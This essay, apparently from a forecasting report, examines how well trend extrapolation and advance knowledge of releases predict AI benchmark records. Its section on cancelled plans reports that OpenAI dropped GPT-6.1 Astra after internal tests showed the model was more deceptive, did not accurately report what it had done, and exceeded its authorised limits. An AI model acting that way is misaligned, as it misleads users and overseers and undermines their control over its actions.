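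Forecasting sites can make double counting easy. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question about the best results before September 2026, lists the launch of GPT-5.4 and an improvement by Claude Opus 4.7 on one of the tests among its "key factors", both as reasons to expect higher scores. These are good reasons to raise a forecast that assumed no new models, but they justify raising one that already follows a trend only if the models came earlier or did better than the trend implied. The list doesn't show which kind of forecast people started with, so it isn't evidence that anyone double counted.

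A forecaster can check her inputs by running the formula for an average sixty days and comparing the result with the trend. If the scheduled model in the example had an ordinary gain of 2.2 points, the expected best would be 163.7, somewhat below the trend's 164.3. Part of this gap comes from the formula. When two models each beat today's record by two points, the formula raises the record by two points in total, whereas on a trend each new record builds on the one before. A half-point gap may therefore be due to the method rather than the schedule.

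### Why a schedule matters less in longer windows

If a release moves from day 70 to day 50, the record on day 60 may change a lot, but the record a year from now will hardly change. A simplified model shows how quickly a schedule becomes less useful as the forecast looks further ahead, though this result is calculated from convenient assumptions and is not a finding about AI.

Suppose the number of record-setting models released during the window follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and each model raises the record by μ points on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the total gain is then m(μ² + σ²), which reflects uncertainty in both the number of records and their sizes.

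Now the forecaster learns that one of the m expected releases is certain to arrive in time. The other m − 1 still contribute (m − 1)(μ² + σ²) to the variance. The certain one contributes only σ², because its size is still unknown. The variance has fallen by μ², so the share of it that the news removes is

μ² / [m(μ² + σ²)].

With μ at 2 points and σ at 1, each expected release adds 5 to the variance of the forecast, 4 from uncertainty about whether it will arrive and 1 from uncertainty about its size. If m is 1, certainty about one release removes 4 out of 5, or 80% of the variance, and the standard deviation drops from 2.2 points to 1.0. If m is 7.4, it removes 4 out of 37, or 11%, and the standard deviation drops only from 6.1 points to 5.7.

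A value of 7.4 corresponds to about a year if a new record comes every seven weeks. Seven weeks is the median time a model has stayed at the top of the ECI, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024. The assumption that σ is half of μ is a little optimistic. In Epoch's data for reasoning models, σ is about 0.7 of μ, mainly because o1 raised the record by 6 points while two other models raised it by less than half a point. The table shows the share of the variance removed under both assumptions.

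| Forecast window | Expected records (m) | Removed if σ = 0.5μ | Removed if σ = 0.7μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 60 days | 1.2 | 65% | 55% |
| 6 months | 3.7 | 22% | 18% |
| 1 year | 7.4 | 11% | 9% |

These figures are for a release that is certain to arrive in time, and a less reliable schedule helps much less. If the release has only a chance r of arriving in time, and the expected total stays at m, the reduction is r² times as large. A 70% chance gives about half the reduction of a certain release, and a 20% chance gives 4% of it. In the seven-week window with σ at half of μ, the share removed falls from 80% to 39% at a 70% chance and to 3% at a 20% chance.

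The model probably exaggerates the value of a schedule, because records have not arrived at random. If they had, the standard deviation of the waits between them would be about equal to the average wait. In Epoch's series, the average is 53 days and the standard deviation is 26. Random arrivals at that pace would also leave about 32% of sixty-day windows without a new record, but only about 13% had none between September 2024 and June 2026. A forecaster who counts the days since the last record therefore already has some of the information in a schedule. The series has only twelve waits, though, and the one after Claude Fable 5 was unusually long.

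The model also leaves out uncertainty about the pace of progress, which a list of coming releases does little to reduce. If the true rate is two points a year above or below the forecaster's estimate, her forecast will be off by 0.3 points after sixty days and by 2 points after a year. Including this uncertainty would make the schedule's share of the total even smaller in long windows.

The release formula also needs a change for long windows. It gives every unlisted model the same score distribution G, although a model that arrives in eleven months will probably be much better than one that arrives next week. The forecaster can split the year into shorter periods, give each one its own λ and a higher G than the last, and multiply the exponentials together. She will have few scheduled models to list for the later periods, so the forecast will depend mostly on how fast she raises G, and the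 trend is the natural basis for choosing that rate.

A release that brings an unusually large gain can still matter to a forecast a year ahead. In the simplified model, the forecaster learns only that a release is coming, not how good it will be. When o1 raised the record by 6 points in December 2024, it added about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Someone with good reason to expect a jump like that could sensibly raise a forecast for the following December. The size of the increase would depend on whether later models built on the jump or whether rivals would have reached the same level by then anyway.

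## How accurate has trend extrapolation been?

In the most thorough backtest of trend extrapolation, the best methods missed frontier scores on ordinary benchmarks by eight to ten percentage points. On the ECI, a straight line would have missed by less than two points on average, both two and six months ahead. Forecasters who expected a slowdown in early 2026 were badly wrong, and there has been some evidence since the autumn that the trend has steepened.

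### A backtest on 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting how well the best language models would do on a benchmark. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions, reasoning and following instructions.

Two of the methods are direct. They fit an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores, either against release date or against the computing power used in training. The other four first predict a model's general capability and then convert it into a benchmark score:

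z = a + b·x, then s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p + q·z))),

where x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, z is general capability and s is the benchmark score. The researchers fitted the straight line to frontier models only. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, because they expected capability to translate into benchmark scores in the same way for strong and weak models.

They tried two measures of general capability, PC-1 and Elo ratings. PC-1 (the first principal component) is the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models, about 80% according to earlier research. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

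Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size and predicted each group from the earlier ones. The table gives the root mean square error on frontier models, which is the square root of the average squared miss. A value of 0.10 means the predictions typically missed by ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
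|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Predicting PC-1 from release date, then benchmark scores from PC-1, reduced the error by about a third compared with predicting scores directly from release date. One likely reason is that general capability rises in a fairly straight line, while progress on individual benchmarks speeds up and slows down. Using Elo in place of PC-1 was the second most accurate method. It is often more practical, because most frontier models have an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark results needed to calculate PC-1.

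These errors are based on very few models, since only a handful in each group were at the frontier, and some test windows were as short as two months. The test also gave every method the actual release dates, so it measured how well a trend predicts a frontier model's score when the release date is known. A real forecaster doesn't know whether a frontier model will come out before the closing date, so her errors would probably be larger.

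In the same study, the researchers also predicted benchmark scores for all models, not just those at the frontier. The error was 0.146 when they used only a model's release date and 0.068 when they used its PC-1 score, a measure of general capability. This matters for release adjustment because knowing how capable a particular model is in general made predictions of its other results about twice as accurate as knowing only when it came out.

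Pimpale and colleagues also used the Elo route to make forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they expected 54% from models in a simple set-up and 87% from the best set-ups. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The higher forecast was about six points too high, although the researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models.

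The gap between the two forecasts is much larger than the forecast error. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers' simple set-up scored about 33%, while the best public one scored 62%. A forecaster who predicts a SWE-bench Verified score without specifying who will run the test and with what tools could be off by 29 points even if they get the trend right.

Their forecasts of dates were much less precise. They expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, they expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

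### Replaying the ECI

One simple check is to extend a straight line through two ECI scores, o1-mini's 136.6 on 12 September 2024 and GPT-5's 150.0 on 7 August 2025. The line rises by 14.8 points a year. It gives 157.4 for 4 February 2026, when the record was 155.1, and 162.4 for 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. For 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it gives 165.9, and Lee reported a score of 166 for the model.

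Two well-placed points could produce that result by luck. In a fairer test, a hypothetical forecaster fits a least-squares line on the first of each month to the scores of every record-setting reasoning model so far, then extends the line sixty days to make a forecast. The table shows her results, using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026.

| Forecast made on | Record that day | Trend forecast for 60 days later | Record 60 days later |
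|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 153.5 | 150.3 |
| 1 October 2025 | 150.0 | 154.7 | 153.1 |
| 1 November 2025 | 150.3 | 154.6 | 155.1 |
| 1 December 2025 | 153.1 | 155.6 | 155.1 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 157.1 | 156.2 |
| 1 February 2026 | 155.1 | 158.2 | 158.5 |
| 1 March 2026 | 156.2 | 159.2 | 161.7 |
| 1 April 2026 | 158.5 | 160.8 | 161.7 |
| 1 May 2026 | 161.7 | 162.6 | 162.5 |
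| 1 June 2026 | 161.7 | 163.8 | 162.5 |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.5 | 165.1 | 162.5 |

Her forecasts missed by 1.3 points on average. Forecasting no change would have missed by an average of 2.3 points, and adding sixty days of growth to the current record would have missed by 1.6. The fitted line was more accurate than the no-change forecast on eight of the eleven dates. It was less accurate in three of the four windows in which the record rose by less than a point.

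The trend line was almost as accurate over six months. For the seven forecasts with a known outcome 180 days later, it missed by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 8.0 for the no-change forecast. Its error barely grew because the slope was about right, and most of the error came from when individual models were released and how good they were.

Release adjustment is meant to reduce that kind of error. The sixty-day forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 points, so even perfect knowledge of every coming model and its score would have improved them by only that much. The possible gain was more than two points in September, March and July, and less than one point in six of the other months.

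The replay makes the trend look more accurate than it should. It uses re-estimated scores that a forecaster in 2025 would not have had, and it counts each score from the model's release date, ignoring evaluation lag. It also assumes that she would have chosen a straight line starting with the first reasoning models, which was a less obvious choice in September 2025, when there were only six record-setters to fit. Because the sixty-day windows overlap, the eleven forecasts provide much less evidence than eleven separate tests would.

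The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so an average forecast error of 1.3 points is small compared with the uncertainty about the model's true capability.

The trend line has been less accurate since September. Epoch's November score for Astra was 169, which is 3.7 points above the line for Astra's release date but within the 90% prediction interval. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the line and at the top of the interval for 9 November. Epoch's change of method may account for about a point of each gap. Two high scores in a row could be due to chance or faster progress, and it isn't yet possible to tell which from this series.

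### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts published in advance are a better test than any replay, because the forecaster can't use hindsight. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's trend in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* and predicted that AI systems would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

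METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the result, which may explain much of why the forecast appears too cautious by several months. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, equal to about four months of growth at the pace METR had measured since 2019.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster now at METR, published a forecast of the longest time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. She withdrew the forecast a month later in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence.

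After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought 24 hours was much too low and expected more than 100. Her January median assumed a doubling about every 185 days, which would have put the frontier at about seven hours in early February. The measured 12 hours was well above that, but METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement alone did not rule out her original path.

Cotra's new forecast relies on the faster trend in the recent data as well as a higher starting point. At the old pace, 12 hours in February would grow to about 41 hours by the end of December, close to her original 80th percentile. Reaching 100 hours would require a doubling every 108 days.

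She had other evidence for that bet. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Companies had also shown AI agents building a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also suggests why horizons might grow faster than exponentially. People can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job, but they can usually split a month of software work into pieces that different people do in parallel. If most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any length. She doubts this would work fully, because someone still has to divide up the project and keep the pieces consistent. But if the argument is even partly right, a trend fitted to short tasks will underestimate progress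 on long ones.

It is too early to grade either of Cotra's forecasts, and grading them may be difficult. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its old tasks unreliable, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, proposes horizon estimates that differ from METR's. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best available models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours. That is above Cotra's January median and well below her revised figure, but Todd derived it from capability scores rather than measuring it on tasks.

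### A slowdown that did not come

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data fitted a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had concluded that the turning point of such a curve, where growth starts to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that it had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

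An S-curve that starts from zero reaches half its final height at its turning point. This curve's turning point was in June 2025, so it implied that the horizon would never exceed twice its level that month. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's old tasks. If the curve passes close to that value, its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

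The slowdown depended partly on how Ge and colleagues measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives weak and strong models equal weight. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so errors on early models, whose horizons were only seconds or minutes long, hardly count, and the few most recent models determine the curve. Each of those recent models had improved on the last by roughly the same amount, which looks like the middle of an S-curve.

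The S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the researchers calculated both errors on the data they had used to fit the curves, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. They said they did not intend a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

The next results contradicted the curve. Its data ended with a model released on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later and scored 320 minutes in METR's January table, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The change of tasks in January explains part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why 12 hours is nearly three times the likely ceiling. Backtests hold back later data because the curve that fits past data best can predict the next model worst, as happened here.

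Ge and colleagues also made a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on that curve. They treated a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it, each following its own S-curve. They proved that when several such technologies multiply, with turning points spread out in time, the total can look exponential until the last of them levels off. On this view, past growth came from a series of breakthroughs, and anyone extending the trend assumes that another will arrive. They estimated the turning point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

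Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that exponential growth must eventually end, but that people usually predict its end too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of growth in solar power, but both trends continued. These cases were chosen to suit the argument, though the essay also describes aircraft speed records, which did level off.

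For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted for time T, the chance that it ends within a further time h is

h / (T + h).

If we date the AI trend from 2019, T is seven years, and the formula gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and about a 2% chance that it ends within sixty days. Dating it from April 2024, when the ECI last changed pace, raises the sixty-day chance to about 6%. The formula is crude, but it suggests that a forecaster with no specific evidence of a change should rarely expect one in the next two months.

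### Did the trend break in late 2026?

By November 2026 there was specific evidence that progress had sped up. METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

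The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

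The figure of 1.4 matters most for forecasting the frontier, and Epoch's public data are roughly consistent with it. The seven ECI records up to October 2025 rise by 12.7 points a year, and the seven from that month to June 2026 rise by 18.3, 1.45 times as fast (GPT-5 Pro is in both groups). A line through the later group would have been at about 171 when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a miss of three points compared with six for Epoch's longer trend. With only seven records in each group, the difference in pace could easily be partly due to chance.

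Some of Anthropic's extra speed came from catching up. In September 2025 its best public model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was three points behind the ECI record. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record, 15.5 points above Sonnet 4.5, so about a fifth of the gain only closed the gap. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* when Claude Mythos Preview scored unexpectedly high in early 2026. He also suggested that Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. Such a run would bring forward progress from later models, and the company couldn't repeat it at the same rate.

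The public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading hard to defend. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October.

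This evidence is relevant to both methods. A faster trend in internal scores is a reason to fit a steeper line, but those scores also belong to particular models that the public can't use yet. Those models will raise the public frontier only if Anthropic releases them or successors built with their help. A forecaster who steepens her trend because of the scores and then adds a gain when Anthropic announces one of the models would be double counting.

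People disagree about what caused the acceleration, which affects how long a faster pace would last. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It made a very uncertain guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI helping the company's researchers. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

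These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because spending covers staff, experiments and the cost of running AI assistants as well as training runs. If spending is the main cause, growth should slow when budgets stop rising so fast, but if AI assistance is, each better model may speed up work on the next one. Outsiders can't tell from METR's report which is the main cause, because of the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

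The dispute matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones. If the whole frontier advanced 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, it would gain about 4 points in sixty days, compared with 2.3 on Epoch's trend line. This 1.7-point difference is not much larger than the line's average error in the replay. Over a year, the difference would grow to ten points.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its long-range forecasts sharply after the report. Eli Lifland, one of its researchers, moved his median forecast for an AI system that could take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR described, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz argues that these forecasters should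 have updated months earlier, because the companies had been publicly describing the same acceleration.

### Benchmark trends and real work

Even an accurate benchmark forecast can overstate what AI systems can do at work. Naam compares time horizons with OpenAI and Google records of how often AI agents complete tasks from employees. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. Horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

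METR expected a gap because it times skilled people who may not know the particular code, and experts who know it can be up to ten times as fast. This could explain much of the difference, but not all of it. Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks.

The gap would matter less for forecasting if it stayed constant, since both measures would then grow at the same rate. Naam argues that it is widening. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. This record covers only five months at one company, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Epoch gave a similar warning in April. The measures on which it found an acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and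 train models on them.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the measure. Its chart of coding ability projected that by late 2026 AI systems would complete tasks that take people months. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is far shorter, and Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. But Lifland says that if METR is right, AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

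## How much is known about AI releases in advance, and how reliable is it?

Forecasters often know that a company has a strong model on the way, but they rarely know the release date a month ahead. Companies also sometimes cancel planned releases, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with a flagship model it had meant to release in October. Even a model that is released on time may not count towards a forecast, because evaluators may not have access to it or may take too long to score it.

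### Where the information comes from

No one seems to have measured how often each kind of advance sign is followed by a release, so any ranking of them is a judgement. The most useful signs show that a finished model exists and that the company has committed to releasing it.

By that standard, the best evidence is a staged preview, in which a company announces a finished model and gives it to a few outsiders first. Google announced its new flagship on 28 October 2026 in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, selected cybersecurity specialists got access first, and trusted partners would get it next. Google had already published prices and test scores but gave no date for the wider release, which came 13 days later, on 10 November, with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

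A forecaster on 28 October therefore knew almost everything about Carbon except when it would be released. But Claude Fable 5.2 set the next ECI record, and Anthropic released it the day before Carbon became generally available.

Company statements vary a lot in how specific they are. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 would probably come out that summer, and it did, on 7 August. His statement was much more useful for a forecast closing at the end of September than for one closing on 31 July.

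Companies also publish results for models they have not released. FutureSearch, a forecasting site that uses AI, cites an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 0.875 on a test called BenchCAD 2.0, against 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra. A result like this helps forecasters estimate how good a coming model could be, but it doesn't indicate a release date, and the company may never release that model.

A decision to hold a model back isn't final either. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first judged it too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. About two months later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

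Press reports and leaks can be more up to date than official statements, but outsiders can't easily check them. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it. Leaks sometimes come from a company's own products. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, people spotted the name in usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This suggested that OpenAI was already running the model and that a release was probably close.

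Developers sometimes test models under code names on public sites. In late April 2024, a strong model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena with no developer named. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that it had been testing the model there under similar names. In Epoch's data, GPT-4o raised the record by 1.2 points. People can try a model that is being tested under a code name, but they have to guess who made it, and the developer may be comparing several versions and may release none of them.

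Retirement notices are probably the weakest sign of an upcoming release, because companies often announce an old model's retirement only after releasing its replacement. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview from its developer service on 14 July. It recommended GPT-4.1, released that same day, as the replacement, so forecasters could learn nothing about GPT-5 from the notice.

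Company conferences have a similar weakness, because their dates are public months ahead but what the company will present is not. OpenAI had presented new products at its developer conference in earlier years, but it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just before the 2026 conference.

### What was public before each record

The table lists the ten models known to have set an ECI record from August 2025 to November 2026, and what the public knew thirty days before each release. The dates and scores for the first eight come from Epoch AI's September data. "Not established" means there is no good evidence for that day, so the company may still have given a signal.

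| Model | Release | ECI | Public thirty days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Vague signal: Altman had said "probably" that summer |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | Already in ChatGPT, but no known date for developer access |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Vague signal: Google's chief executive had said it would come that year |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | No known signal |
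| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Not established |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | Not established |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | Vague signal: Anthropic had revealed Mythos Preview in April |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 169 | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | Not established |

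Of the ten models, three had a vague signal, one was already in use but had no known release date for developers, and one had no known signal. Evidence for the other five is missing. None of the five with evidence had a release date known a month ahead, so the share of all ten that did could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Even a complete table would cover only ten models from three companies, and six of them are OpenAI releases from before its security problems in the summer of 2026.

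Releases in this period came so close together that a forecaster looking thirty days ahead would have needed to know about two unreleased generations of models at once. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.1 thirty days before GPT-5.2 Pro, or GPT-5.3 Codex thirty days before GPT-5.4 Pro.

The last two rows are less certain than the others. Epoch's September data end in mid-August, so they don't show whether Claude Fable 5.1 briefly held the record. Anthropic released that model on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), two days before GPT-6 Astra came out.

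The last two scores also come from Epoch's new statistical method, which Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results depend on how Epoch handles perfect scores. The S-curve behind the index never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch has to trim perfect scores slightly before fitting the curve. The amount trimmed probably matters most for the strongest models, which get the most scores of 100%.

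### How often the record changes

The Decoder counted 17 changes of leader on the ECI up to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the two longest leads were GPT-4's, at about a year, and o1's, at a little over three months. Changes have not become more frequent since June. Claude Fable 5 held the record for 86 days and GPT-6 Astra for 67, unless Fable 5.1 held it in between.

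Epoch's data list 78 models released between 7 August 2025 and 13 August 2026, and only eight of them set a record. All eight came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together released 38 of the 78. The other 40 came from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. News of a coming model is therefore of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know which company is releasing it and whether it is a flagship.

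Even a forecaster who knows the name of a coming flagship model may not know the most important detail, whether a stronger version will be released with it. For each of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI released an ordinary and a Pro version on the same day. The ordinary versions beat the standing record by less than 0.3 points, while the Pro versions beat it by 2.0 to 3.2. Someone who knew that GPT-5.5 was coming on 23 April, but not that a Pro version would come with it, could have missed nearly all of the gain.

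### Plans that failed

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of a planned release being cancelled. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

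Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which draws on Reuters, explains why OpenAI abandoned the model before launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model avoided tasks less often than before but fell short on staying within its authorised limits and telling users about its actions. OpenAI gave no new release date.

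The public may have learned of the October plan only when it learned of the cancellation. If so, GPT-6.1 Astra was never a scheduled release in the sense used here, and the plan could not have misled forecasters who relied on public information, though someone with inside knowledge of it would have made a worse forecast than they did.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came 50 days after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. The cancellation removed a likely new record from the period covered by a forecast closing on 31 October, but was closer to a delay of a few weeks for a forecast closing at the end of the year, although OpenAI released a different model.

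Version numbers can also raise false expectations. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller models, in May 2026, so a forecaster could easily have expected a Gemini 3.5 Pro to follow. Google instead released 3.6 Flash in July and 3.7 Flash in August, and Epoch's data, which run to mid-August, include no Pro model newer than February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's models still improved, with Gemini 3.7 Flash scoring 2.5 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released its next flagships, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, in the autumn.

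Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days after its launch. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page records that the company later restored access. The suspension did not remove the model's ECI record, which Epoch still dates to 9 June, but it could have changed the answer to a question about the best model people could use on a given day.

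Pauses in training affect release dates less directly, because they delay only models that still need training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after what Standart describes as a delay to strengthen security. That delay included the two-week pause in August, which covered reinforcement learning for models meant for release.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to FutureSearch, reinforcement learning on its most advanced models resumed on 1 October under strict containment, with no live internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra was released 47 days later. No release date for that model had been published before the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed it. More pauses are possible, since OpenAI's leaders have promised to hold back further scaling if they become less able to monitor the models.

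Most of these problems involved safety or security. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour and paused training after security incidents. Both OpenAI and Google restricted early access to their flagship models, partly because of the models' hacking abilities. Google also takes part in voluntary pre-release testing with the US authorities. Forecasters should therefore allow for delays even when a model is finished and scores well.

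### When a release does not count

A company can release a model on time without making it available to the people who score it. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, although the general public could not use it, and the model raised that measure of the frontier. Epoch's September data contain no ECI score for the model, so it had no effect on the ECI frontier. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, announced on 8 May, also has an entry in Epoch's data, but as an unreleased system with no ECI score.

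Later Mythos models are easier to handle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A question limited to publicly available models can therefore count Fable 5.2 but not Mythos 5.2.

For most evaluators, whether a preview model counts depends on access through an API, the service that lets outside programs send questions to a model. Gemini 3 Pro set its ECI record as a preview because developers could use it from the first day, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon's preview was open only to invited testers.

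API access can come long after a model is announced. GPT-5 Pro had been available in ChatGPT since 7 August 2025, two months before the API release that Epoch uses to date its record. Epoch's data show that xAI announced Grok-3 mini on 19 February 2025 and API access followed 49 days later, on 9 April. The gap for OpenAI's o3 was 117 days.

Safeguards can also lower a public model's benchmark score. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Claude Fable 5 may refuse questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or building advanced AI, or pass them to a less capable model. A benchmark with many such questions would partly measure the safeguards or the weaker model. This could affect METR's results, because its tasks include machine learning and cybersecurity.

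The problem also affects scores that developers publish. Google tested Carbon's cybersecurity skills without the model's usual protections, and Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in real software. An outside evaluator using the public version might get a lower score. Scores can also change after launch if the developer adjusts the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5's biology safeguards block fewer harmless questions.

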